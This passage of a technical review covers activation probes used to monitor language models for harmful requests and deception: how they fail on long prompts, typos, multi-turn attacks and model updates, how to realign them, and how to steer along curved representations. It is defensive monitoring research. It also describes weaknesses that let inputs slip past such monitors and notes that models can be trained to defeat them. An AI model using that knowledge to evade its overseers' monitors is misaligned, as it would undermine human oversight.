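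Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on long ones made by adding requests to large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
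| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

The linear probe missed nearly all the long attacks, mainly because averaging diluted them. Another linear probe, which took the highest value of a running average, missed only 1.7% of them, but it flagged 14% of the long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

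Training the attention probe on long prompts fixed it without any change to its design, but made training 22 times as expensive. Rolling attention did almost as well when trained only on short prompts. A better design can therefore sometimes make up for missing training data, if the developer knows how the new inputs will differ. A better design helped less with multi-turn attacks, in which the harmful purpose emerges over several messages. Only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were attacks of this kind.

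The table exaggerates the disadvantage of linear probes, because the team had tuned its training procedure for larger probes. On 12 public classification tasks where the training and test data were alike, the team's linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for ordinary logistic regression from an earlier study and 0.975 for the attention probe. A fairer estimate of the attention probe's gain over a linear probe is therefore about 0.03, and part of that may come from pooling.

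The ranking also depends on how heavily each kind of mistake counts. The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. MultiMax missed the fewest long attacks in the table but has a poor weighted error because of its false alarms. A developer who cares more about missed attacks might prefer MultiMax.

### Training coverage against boundary shape

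To find out whether a probe fails because of its flat boundary or its training data, researchers can change one and keep the other fixed. Two studies of deception allow this comparison.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* trained probes on general examples of honest and deceptive responses, then tested them on four other kinds of lie, such as a model denying that it knows how to do something dangerous or hiding that it knows the user's gender. In Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, logistic regression averaged an AUROC of 0.47 and the quadratic probe 0.42.

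Scores varied widely around these averages. At the deeper of the two layers tested, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.84 when the model pretended to be something it was not, such as human, but 0.13 when it denied hazardous knowledge. Reversing the sign of the scores would turn 0.13 into 0.87, so the flat probe had found a useful direction for these denials, but its training data had given that direction the wrong sign.

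In Gemma-2-27B, the quadratic probe averaged 0.54 and logistic regression 0.49. Most of the difference came from the denials of hazardous knowledge. On the raw activations, the score for these denials rose from 0.35 with logistic regression, which is a reversed ranking, to 0.54 with the quadratic probe, which is roughly chance. The study did not test whether differences between probes were statistically significant.

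New training data made a much larger difference. The study also trained a separate linear probe on half of each test dataset and tested it on the other half, and these probes averaged 0.93 in Mistral. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.47 above, because these probes read a different token, at the end of a follow-up question asking whether the last response was deceptive. But a linear probe trained on the general examples and applied to the same follow-up question averaged only 0.41. In Gemma, the corresponding figures were 0.77 and 0.50.

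In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) varied the training data in a more targeted way. Like Bajwa and Poesio, they trained probes on the same statements, preceded once by an honest instruction and once by a deceptive one. They wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets with Gemma-2-9B. The standard instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen on a small validation set, raised this to 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 types separately for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

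The figure of 0.797 is somewhat too high, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each probe after seeing the test results. The best probe on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance. On artificial datasets for each type of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases. So matching a probe to the named threat helps, but it doesn't reliably identify the best probe. The 16 probes also fell into only four groups with similar scores, so a monitor may not need all of them.

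In a comparison of 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5%. The team concludes that the probes detect the intention to deceive rather than the content of a lie. But these percentages depend on how widely each factor varied. All the training sets consisted of factual statements, so the comparison does not show whether more realistic examples would change performance.

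Realistic examples made the largest difference. Linear probes trained on 80% of each dataset and tested on the rest had an AUROC of at least 0.993 for nine of the ten datasets. The table compares the effect of new data with that of a new kind of probe.

| Change | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| **New training data, still linear** | | |
| Ten deception datasets, Gemma-2-9B | 0.689 on average | At least 0.993 on nine |
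| Four kinds of lie, Mistral | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| Four kinds of lie, Gemma-2-27B | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| **New kind of probe, same kind of data** | | |
| Linear to quadratic, Mistral | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Linear to quadratic, Gemma-2-27B | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Linear to attention, 12 public tasks | 0.944 | 0.975 |

Some of the near-perfect scores may come from shortcuts, such as differences between the prompts for honest and deceptive responses, so the scores are an upper estimate of the benefit of better coverage. They still show that a flat boundary rarely limits a probe's performance within a single dataset.

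Deception could still have a curved representation. A linear probe trained on one stretch of a curve works there and fails elsewhere, as it did for the averages from 300 to 700. Several separate concepts would produce the same pattern. In either case, a nonlinear probe trained on only one part has no examples from which to learn the rest. The recurrent network that failed on a new grasping task had the same problem.

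A probe's training data has to cover the situations where the monitor will be used, and more variety alone does not ensure that. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, probes trained on a mixture of fabrication, omission and exaggeration did not do best on any of the four test datasets. The mixture covered more kinds of lie, but not the kinds in the tests. It also had no more examples in total, so each kind had fewer.

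### The claim that deception needs geometric detection

Manson (2025), in *Curved Inference II*, argues that naturally developing deception will leave complex geometric traces that linear probes cannot detect. The argument starts from a reasonable concern. Linear probes were very good at detecting "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared, but those researchers warned that the clear signal might be a by-product of how they had inserted the trigger.

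Manson's alternative follows a token's activation as it moves through the layers of the model. It adds up the length Sᵢ and the curvature κᵢ of each step:

A′ = Σ (Sᵢ + γ·κᵢ)

where γ sets the weight of the curvature. This is the curvature of one token's path through the layers, not of the surface that a concept traces across many inputs. A concept could lie on a straight line at every layer even though each token takes a winding path between layers.

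The experiments used two small models, Gemma3-1b and LLaMA3.2-3b, in conversations where the assistant had a reason to hide information about an earlier recommendation. Three other language models labelled the answers for openness and evasiveness. A′ differed between the labels in most of the LLaMA comparisons and some of the Gemma comparisons. But A′ was lower for evasive answers than for explanatory ones, which does not fit well with the idea that deception takes extra geometric work.

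Manson did not train a linear probe on these conversations, so the study provides no evidence that a linear probe would have failed. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues detected uninstructed deception with linear probes, and so did Luikham.

One of the study's main results also rests on very little data. For one set of Gemma answers, the p-value fell from 0.555 to 0.048 when Manson kept only the answers on which all three labelling models agreed. That left 63 answers, 60 of which had the same label, so the comparison depends on the other three. A′ correlated above 0.99 with both its length and curvature components, so the results can't show whether curvature adds anything to length. A fair test would compare A′ with a linear probe on the same held-out answers and at the same false-alarm rate.

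### Turning activations into text

All the probes above need a developer to decide in advance what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a readout that doesn't. One copy of the language model turns an activation h into a written explanation z, and a second copy turns z back into an activation ĥ. Training adjusts both to minimise the average of

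‖h − ĥ‖²

The explanation has to contain enough information to rebuild the activation. The formula doesn't require the explanation to be readable, so the team first trains both copies on summaries of the text the model was processing, and then penalises the first copy if its output differs too much from ordinary language.

The reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variance in the activations, so they could miss a concept with a weak signal. The explanations also contain false details, although their general themes are usually right. For example, an explanation of a text about a dynasty might name a king from that dynasty whom the text never mentions. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

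This makes the method better suited to investigation than to automatic alarms. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the explanations suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the team to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. References to being tested also appeared more often in explanations of evaluation transcripts than of real conversations, and less often after the team made the tests more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not directly check what the model believed, but one would expect these changes if the explanations were tracking its beliefs.

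Generating a paragraph to explain every activation takes far more compute than calculating a weighted sum. A developer can instead generate explanations only for a sample of missed cases and false alarms, look for a property missing from the training data, and collect labelled examples of it to train a probe.

### A decision rule

A developer can start with logistic regression and the difference-of-means direction, and add complexity only when a test shows what is missing.

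1. Label a few hundred examples from the setting where the monitor will work. Train a new linear probe on some of them and compare it with the existing probe on the rest. If the new probe does much better, add these examples to the training data and keep the flat boundary. If both do badly, check the labels, the layer and the token before trying a nonlinear probe.
2. If the probe works on short inputs but misses the same content in long ones, change the pooling. Measure false alarms on harmless inputs of the same length.
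3. If the concept has several subtypes, first train one linear probe on all of them. Use a set of probes only if it catches more at the same total false-alarm rate. A set has the advantage of showing which subtype caused an alarm.
4. Switch between probes only if the activations clearly show which one to use and every cluster has enough labelled examples. Send activations that are far from every cluster to a reviewer.
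5. If the level of a graded concept matters, use a family of probes with labelled examples across the whole range.
6. Choose a quadratic probe or a neural network only if it beats the linear probe on topics or subtypes left out of training, at the false-alarm rate the monitor will use. Repeat the training from several random starting points, because results for some nonlinear probes vary widely. If the gain is similar, prefer a low-rank quadratic probe, since a developer can inspect its few directions and compare them with those of other concepts.
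7. If no probe is accurate enough by itself, let it decide the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to a language model. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, one such combination had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty was large. Set the lower threshold with care, because the language model never sees an attack that the probe confidently dismisses.

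## Keeping a probe valid when inputs and models change

A probe that works when a developer installs it can fail later if the inputs or the model change. If a concept's representation is curved, a change in inputs alone can make the probe fail, because the best direction on one part of the curve may be useless on another.

### A direction that is right only locally

Suppose the activation for a concept's value θ lies at (cos θ, sin θ), on a circle of radius 1. A developer trains a difference-of-means probe to distinguish 20° from −20°. The line between those two points is vertical, so the probe's score is sin θ, and the natural threshold is 0, halfway between the two scores.

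Later the inputs shift along the circle by an angle φ, and the probe has to tell φ + 20° from φ − 20°. The gap between the scores is now

sin(φ + 20°) − sin(φ − 20°) = 2 · sin 20° · cos φ

If the noise puts the original two values three standard deviations apart, the probe performs as follows:

| Shift along the circle | Separation (standard deviations) | AUROC | False alarms at the old threshold |
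|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.0 | 0.98 | 7% |
| 30° | 2.6 | 0.97 | 78% |
| 60° | 1.5 | 0.86 | Over 99% |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 | Over 99% |
| 120° | −1.5 | 0.14 | Over 99% |

The threshold fails at much smaller shifts than the ranking does, because the scores for both values rise together. After a shift of 30°, subtracting the average of the new inputs brings false alarms back down to about 10%, and this requires no labels if the two values are still equally common. But it does not improve the ranking after a shift of 90°, where the probe's direction is perpendicular to the direction that separates the two values.

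Directions can also differ between contexts for other reasons. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) estimated the direction that most promotes a concept in each of eight neutral contexts. A direction kept only 10–40% of its alignment when moved to another context, and in early layers, directions from different contexts were nearly perpendicular. These directions were chosen for their effect on the output, so the directions that probes use may change less between contexts.

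A probe can reverse during a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 27B to tell factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. After a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model gave a few reversed answers, the probe ranked wrong answers above right ones. The probe might have been detecting the answer the model was supposed to give, so the team added opposite-day examples to the training data. The new probe still reversed in two replayed conversations, one about the model's own consciousness and another in which the model praised the power of chakras and called itself a god.

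In these two conversations, though, the reversal affected only questions about the topic under discussion, and the probe's output on basic science facts stayed roughly the same. This suggests that particular claims had moved across the probe's boundary while the direction for factuality had not rotated. Realigning the probe would not fix that, and a check using only general-knowledge questions would miss it.

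### Typos and unfamiliar attacks

A much smaller change to the input can also move an activation a long way. In *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026), one mistyped letter rotated the activation at the changed token by an average of 43–56 degrees in three models, while the activation's length stayed about the same. The effect fell below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens, so a typo matters most when it is close to the token that the probe reads. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a typo ten tokens earlier rotated the activation at the end of the message by 4.7 degrees, while changing a final question mark to a slash rotated it by 26.4 degrees. For comparison, activations from different prompts were 34.6 degrees apart at that token.

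The team trained a linear probe to detect malicious messages from the last token of the user's turn, then added about three ordinary typing errors to each test message, most of them near the end. The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the share of malicious messages that the probe caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. A small neural network reading the same token lost just as much, so a curved boundary was no help. Reading more tokens did help, although the best way to combine them depended on where the errors were:

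| Readout | Detection lost, errors near the end | Detection lost, errors in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 12.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, average of all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| MultiMax | 0.5 | 3.9 |

The second kind of error is a stress test and doesn't represent normal typing. It often changed the model's response too, so some of that loss may reflect a real change in how the model processed the message.

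Training the last-token probe on messages with typos raised its detection rate from 85.4% to 93.8%. Reading the probe at a later position worked better. David and colleagues added a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, read the probe at the end of that text, and discarded the text before the model replied. Most of the disturbance from the typos had faded by that point, and a probe trained there caught 98.7% of the malicious messages with typos.

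Unfamiliar data degraded the probes more than typos did. When the team left whole datasets out of training, AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the type of probe, even with no typos added.

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) studied this problem with 13 datasets, nine of which contained malicious messages. They tested each linear probe on a dataset left out of its training data. They also tried ending the added text with a request to classify the message as malicious or benign. The table gives averages over those nine datasets.

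| Model | AUROC, no added text | AUROC, classification request | Caught at 1% false alarms, no added text | Caught at 1% false alarms, classification request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 | 0.94 | 31% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.94 | 0.95 | 30% | 35% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.92 | 0.95 | 18% | 42% |

Even with an AUROC above 0.9, the detection rates would be poor for most monitors. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Asking Llama to sort messages into meaningless classes "A" and "B" raised the AUROC almost as much as the real request did, but lowered the detection rate to 22%.

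The Gemma results also show that a probe's direction can depend on which token the probe reads. Without the added text, the difference-of-means directions for different sources of attacks were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.18. With a classification request, the average cosine was 0.90. The attacks were the same in both cases, so the low cosine came from reading a token where the model's shared representation of malicious messages was hard to find, not from the lack of one. In Llama and Qwen, a direction learned from some sources worked well on the others without added text.

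### How decoders survive a change of neurons

Neuroscientists face a more severe version of the model-replacement problem. Electrodes in the brain shift and degrade, so a decoder trained on one set of neurons soon receives signals from a different set.

Patterns of activity across a neural population can be more stable than the activity of its individual neurons, which is one reason for optimism. *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors* compared monkeys' motor cortex activity across several wrist and grasping tasks. A single recording channel's activity in one task had an average correlation of only 0.11 to 0.15 with its activity in another. But the 12-dimensional flat subspaces that contained most of the population's activity had similar orientations. The three smallest angles between the subspaces for two tasks averaged 8, 11 and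 15 degrees, well below the team's chance thresholds of 31, 39 and 45 degrees. The subspace from one task captured 83% as much of another task's variance as that task's own subspace did.

One decoder may not work in every setting, even when the settings share a subspace, because the best direction within that subspace can differ between them. This would explain how Ma and colleagues' linear decoders could fail on new grasping tasks even though motor cortex reuses many of its activity patterns.

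When the task stays the same and only the recorded neurons change, alignment can keep an old decoder working. Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, recorded from six monkeys that repeated a reaching task, in some cases for about two years. They aligned each later day with the first by canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of two sets of signals that correlate most strongly:

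1. Reduce each day's activity to its main principal components, ten for the primary motor cortex.
2. Choose the same number of reaches to each target on both days, and put them in the same order. Each row of the first day's table, A, then describes the same moment of the same movement as the matching row of the later day's table, B.
3. Write each table as A = Q_A R_A and B = Q_B R_B, where the columns of each Q are perpendicular and have length 1. This removes differences in scale and in how the signals overlap.
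4. Compare the two with a singular value decomposition, Q_Aᵀ Q_B = U S Vᵀ. The diagonal entries of S are the canonical correlations. They are all 1 if one table is an exact, reversible linear mixture of the other.
5. Convert the later day's activity into the first day's coordinates, and apply the old decoder to the result:

B′ = B · R_B⁻¹ · V · Uᵀ · R_A

Decoders for hand velocity performed almost as well on aligned activity as decoders trained on the same day, but much worse without alignment. In one example, a classifier used activity from premotor cortex to predict which of eight targets a monkey was about to reach for. It was right 73% of the time on the day it was trained. On another day, it was right 54% of the time with alignment, while a classifier that used the raw neural activity was right 23% of the time.

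*Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable* applied the same method to two people who imagined moving an arm, one over 1,106 days and the other over 871. *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* used it to align recordings from different animals, which is closer to moving a probe between separately trained models. But *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* reports that brain–computer interfaces often need daily recalibration.

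The method makes three assumptions. The first is that the rows match, which is why the monkeys had to repeat the same task. The second is that a linear map relates the two days. When Gallego and colleagues distorted one day's activity with a nonlinear transformation, both the alignment and the decoding got much worse. The third is that there are many more rows than columns. With 100 components per table and 150 rows, at least 50 of the canonical correlations equal 1 even if the tables are unrelated. A developer should therefore fit the alignment on some examples and test it on others.

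Matching rows is easy for language models, because a developer can run the same prompts, which don't need labels, through the old and new versions. Alignment need not slow the monitor down, because the developer can build the conversion into the probe's weights instead of converting each activation, as *A brain machine interface framework for exploring proactive control of smart environments* does for a neural decoder. If the new activation is M times the old one, the probe's weights w become (M⁻¹)ᵀw, while a steering vector v becomes Mv. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) also uses different rules to move probes and steering vectors between models.

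If the two models have activations of the same size, a simpler choice is orthogonal Procrustes alignment, which allows only rotations and reflections. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) points out that this method also assumes paired examples and a linear relationship. The pairs determine the rotation only along directions in which their activations vary. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) aligned activations for different languages using 750 claims, which left the rotation undetermined in much of a space with at least 3,072 dimensions. This did little harm there because those directions carried at most 1.7% of a new activation, but they could carry more for prompts unlike the fitting data.

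### Probes on successor models

Alignment may be unnecessary when the new model was trained from the old one. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to detect harmful requests. Tsatsos then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each model, the developer's instruction-tuned chat model and a distilled model trained on reasoning written by a stronger model.

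The training data came from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as "kill" in requests about killing a Python process or a person. A second test used 1,319 prompts from OR-Bench that sound harmful but are harmless, and 655 that are toxic.

| | Distilled successors | Instruction-tuned successors |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation of the difference-of-means direction | 31° to 35° | 17° to 34° |
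| Change in AUROC, XSTest | −0.011 to +0.010 | −0.006 to +0.027 |
| Change in AUROC, OR-Bench | −0.015 to +0.042 | +0.011 to +0.053 |

A rotation of this size reduces a probe's performance only slightly. If the noise is equal in every direction, a probe keeps cos θ of the separation after a rotation of θ. For the distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B, the direction had rotated by 35 degrees, and a newly trained probe had an AUROC of 0.930 on XSTest. The old probe should therefore keep 82% of the separation and have an AUROC of 0.886, and its measured AUROC was 0.897.

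The direction can also turn without making the old probe less accurate. Suppose safe and unsafe prompts are three standard deviations apart on the first axis, and further training adds a difference of 1.73 standard deviations on a second axis. The direction between the averages turns by 30 degrees, but the separation is still three for a probe that reads only the first axis. A new probe could use both axes, which would give a separation of 3.46. Something like this may have happened here, because a probe trained on the successor outperformed the original probe on the base model in all eight cases.

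Tsatsos also built 38 other directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How", and distillation rotated most of them about as far. The angle between the old and new directions is therefore a poor test of whether a probe still works.

The probes were not good filters at their default threshold. On the base models, they caught 59–81% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts and flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but they also flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. On the distilled models, they flagged 38–68% of those harmless prompts, even though the AUROC had hardly changed.

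The main reason is that the probes partly detect whether a request sounds harmful. On XSTest they had an AUROC of 0.88–0.93, far above the 0.73 of a classifier given only the text. On OR-Bench they reached 0.67–0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. The probes responded to how a request sounds on both the base models and their successors, so successful transfer preserves a probe's errors as well as its accuracy.

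A new threshold would not solve this. If the scores in each group are normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold that flags only 10% of the harmless but alarming prompts would catch just 25–55% of the toxic ones. Thresholds that caught 90% of unsafe prompts on XSTest caught only 19–34% of toxic prompts on OR-Bench.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that storing a model's weights at lower precision left most probes intact, but that fine-tuning often made them stale. The signal usually survived fine-tuning, but the probe's old direction no longer matched it. The effect varied sharply between monitors, so one probe surviving an update is weak evidence that another will.

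Separately trained models usually share no coordinates at all. A standard probe moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B performs at chance, although their activations have the same size. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid the problem by describing each input by its angles to a few hundred fixed example prompts, called anchors:

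rᵢ = arccos( g(x) · g(aᵢ) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(aᵢ)‖) )

g(x) and g(aᵢ) are the joined activations from every layer for the input and for anchor i. Rotating the whole space leaves these angles unchanged, so a probe trained on the angles needs no alignment. The team used other labelled models to choose the most portable probe. On average, the chosen probes kept at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC when moved to another model.

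Some probes failed completely when transferred, which the averages don't show. A transferred probe that predicted whether a model would solve a maths problem had an AUROC of only 0.52 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. A probe trained on that model reached about 0.79, so the information was present but the transferred boundary didn't capture it. A developer needs labelled examples from the new model to discover such a failure.

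### A maintenance routine

A developer can catch most of these failures with a few regular checks.

1. Before deployment, leave out whole datasets and types of conversation as well as individual examples. Include long conversations, with test questions about the topic under discussion, and messages with typos near the token that the probe reads. Report the detection rate at the planned false-alarm rate for each dataset, because an average can hide a dataset on which the probe catches almost nothing.

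2. In use, measure how far each activation x is from the training data. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a measure that needs no labels, the Mahalanobis distance:

   D(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ (C + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ)

μ is the average training activation, C describes the spread around it, and the small constant λ keeps the calculation stable. A distance of 3 from μ adds 36 to D along an axis with a standard deviation of 0.5, but only 1 along an axis with a standard deviation of 3 (ignoring λ). A reviewer should check inputs with unusually high D. The probe can still be wrong when D is low, because an activation similar to the training data can be on the wrong side of the boundary.

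3. Reset the threshold regularly on recent harmless inputs of the kind the monitor actually sees. This takes a large sample. If the true false-alarm rate is 1%, a test on 10,000 harmless inputs will usually measure between 0.8% and 1.2%, while a test on 500 could easily measure anything from 0.2% to 1.8%.

4. Label a sample of recent inputs, including some that the probe did not flag, since harmless inputs alone can't reveal missed cases. If the AUROC has fallen, first check whether the new positive examples contain clear signs of the concept, because diluted labels lower the score of even a perfect probe.

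5. After every model update, run a saved set of labelled prompts through the new model, and repeat the earlier comparison between the old probe and a newly trained one.

| Result after the update | Response |
|---|---|
| The old probe ranks as well as the new one, but flags more or fewer inputs | Reset the threshold |
| The new probe ranks much better | Align the old probe using unlabelled prompts, and retrain it if that fails |
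| Both rank badly | Try other layers, tokens and ways of pooling, then collect better labels |
| Both rank well, but both flag harmless inputs that sound harmful | Add such inputs to the training data as negative examples |

If the developer has a few hundred suitable labels, retraining a linear probe may be easier than aligning it. Alignment is more useful when labels are scarce or when the developer has to transfer many probes at once.

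The developer should repeat these checks even when the first results are good. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) illustrates that models can be trained in ways that defeat activation monitors, so measuring the geometry once doesn't guarantee that a probe will stay valid.

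## Steering along a curved representation

A linear probe's score depends only on how far an activation lies along the probe's weight vector. The probe can therefore work well even if a concept's curve bends in perpendicular directions, because that bending doesn't change the score. But the model's later layers use the whole activation, so a developer who wants to steer along the curve has to move the activation in the directions in which the curve bends, not just along the weight vector.

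In the earlier example of seven days on a circle, the direction from Monday to Thursday separates those two days perfectly, but the straight path between them passes within 0.22 radii of the centre. Tuesday or Wednesday is the closest day for two thirds of the path along the circle from Monday to Thursday, but for only 29% of the straight path. Throughout that 29%, the activation is at most 0.36 radii from the centre. Distance from the centre reflects how strongly the model represents any day at all, so steering halfway from Monday to Thursday may not produce a clear day.

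How much this matters depends on the size of the bend compared with normal variation. In the earlier example with five levels of stakes, a straight push from level 1 to level 5 passes 1.5 standard deviations from the average for level 3. Activations often fall that far from an average, so the push would probably do little harm. Doubling the push would put the activation 5.2 standard deviations beyond level 5, where activations don't normally fall. For gently curved concepts, pushing too far is a bigger risk than taking a straight path between levels.

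### Familiar and unfamiliar patterns in the brain

Patrick Sadtler and colleagues studied what happens when a task requires activity outside the normal manifold in *Neural constraints on learning* (2014). Monkeys moved a cursor on a screen with the activity of neurons in their motor cortex. The team first found a ten-dimensional flat subspace that captured most of the variation the neurons shared. It then changed the mapping from neural activity to cursor movement in one of two ways:

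- **Within the manifold.** The cursor still responded to patterns inside the subspace, but each pattern now moved it differently. The monkeys could regain control by using familiar patterns in new situations.
- **Outside the manifold.** Good control now required patterns outside the subspace, which the neurons did not normally produce.

Within a single session, the monkeys readily learned the first kind of mapping but made much less progress on the second. Oby and colleagues reported in 2019 that monkeys could produce new patterns after several days of practice, so the manifold is not an absolute limit.

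The experiment is only a partial precedent for steering, because the manifold was flat and the difficulty was in producing unusual patterns. A developer can impose any pattern on a language model immediately, but it is unclear how the later layers will respond to a pattern that did not occur in training.

Neuroscience also shows why researchers need interventions. Even if a decoder can read a variable from a brain area, the animal may not use that area's activity. In 2016, Katz and colleagues silenced neurons in LIP, the area described earlier whose activity closely tracks a monkey's decisions. The monkeys' accuracy did not measurably change. Silencing another area, whose activity was less closely related to the decisions, made the monkeys much less accurate. Later experiments found that silencing LIP biased decisions, but the bias faded as other areas compensated.

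Steering is the equivalent test for a language model, but curvature makes its results harder to interpret. If pushing the activation in a straight line has no effect, the model may not use the concept, or the push may have moved the activation to a region the later layers can't decode. A very large push that has an effect may have triggered a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. An intervention that keeps the activation on the manifold gives better evidence in both cases.

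### Following a fitted curve

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* tests such an intervention on Llama-3.1-8B. The model answers questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", along with similar ones about months, letters and ages. The method has four steps:

1. **Fit a curve.** At layer 28 of 32, draw a smooth curve s(u) through the average activations for each correct answer, where u is the position along the curve. The curve is a closed loop for weekdays and months and has two ends for letters and ages.
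2. **Choose a path.** To go from one average, h₀, to another, h₁, let t rise from 0 to 1. The straight path is (1 − t)h₀ + t·h₁. The curved path is s((1 − t)u₀ + t·u₁), which interpolates the position on the curve instead of the activation.
3. **Intervene.** At each of 50 points along the path, replace the model's activation with that point and let the model finish its computation.
4. **Compare with normal behaviour.** Fit a second curve to the model's answer probabilities when nobody intervenes. Then measure how far each steered output p is from the nearest distribution q on that curve:

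   d = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

The distance is 0 if the steered output exactly matches a normal one. The table shows this distance summed along each path, then averaged over pairs of start and end values.

| Task | Straight path | Curved path | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 2.7 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 3.0 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 2.9 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 2.6 |

Probability moved steadily from one value to the next on the curved path, but jumped between values that were not neighbours on the straight path. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* shows this for weekdays, where the straight path also made the model predict words that weren't days. This is consistent with the straight path passing close to the centre of the circle.

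The two paths start and end at the same average activations, so they differ only in between. If a developer just wants to change "Monday" to "Thursday", the curve offers no advantage. Some of the curve's success between the endpoints is unsurprising, because it passes through the average activation for Wednesday, and inserting that activation should make the model say "Wednesday".

A second experiment avoids this problem by starting from the outputs. The team chose a path along the curve of normal outputs, then searched for activations that would produce it. The search did not use the fitted activation curve as a target, but the resulting paths had a similar shape. The fitted curve accounted for 75–78% of the variation in these paths for weekdays, months and letters, compared with 23–42% for straight paths. For ages, the figures were 47% and 24%, so the match was much looser.

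The method also worked on a surface with two coordinates. The team assigned words to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a long sequence of words from a random walk on the grid. The model learned which words were neighbours from this sequence alone. Steering along one coordinate of the fitted surface moved the model's predictions up or down the grid with little sideways movement, while steering in a straight line made them jump.

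Another test used a small video model that predicts the movement of a car in a valley. Steering along a straight line produced frames with a blurred or ambiguous car, while steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill. These frames are better evidence than the probabilities the team calculated for this model. The team based those probabilities on an activation's distance from the average activation for each car position, and activations on the curve score well on that measure almost by definition.

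The language-model results come from layer 28, which is close to the output, and may not hold in the middle layers, where developers often steer. Gupta and colleagues also found that steering around the weekday circle worked more smoothly near the output than at an early layer.

### Changing one belief without disturbing another

Activations usually vary in more than the oversight concept, so a developer needs to know what else steering will change. Sarfati and colleagues could measure these side effects precisely in their experiment with lists of random numbers, because the model's predictions had only two important properties, their average and their spread.

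The team tried to raise the predicted average from 300 to 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. Steering in a straight line, by adding half the difference between the mean activations for averages of 300 and 700, moved the average as intended but made the predictions much more spread out. Steering along a curve through the activations for intermediate averages kept the standard deviation close to 100.

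The extra spread may mean that straight steering moved the model into something like its normal state of uncertainty, rather than into a region its activations never visit. When the input numbers themselves switched from an average of 300 to one of 700, the model's predicted average changed quickly, but its predictions became more spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The extra spread is still a side effect of steering, and a check for abnormal activations might miss it.

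When Sarfati and colleagues steered along the difference between their probe vectors for 300 and 700, the spread again increased. Steering along a path built from all the probes avoided this, but only between about 300 and 500. Adding the curve for the average to the curve for the spread also did not reproduce the activations for every combination of the two. A developer who wants to control two properties at once may therefore need examples of their combinations.

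An independent reproduction in May 2026 confirmed the main steering results. Steering in a straight line widened the spread of the predictions, while steering along the activation curve kept it fairly steady. The path built from probes also worked over part of the range.

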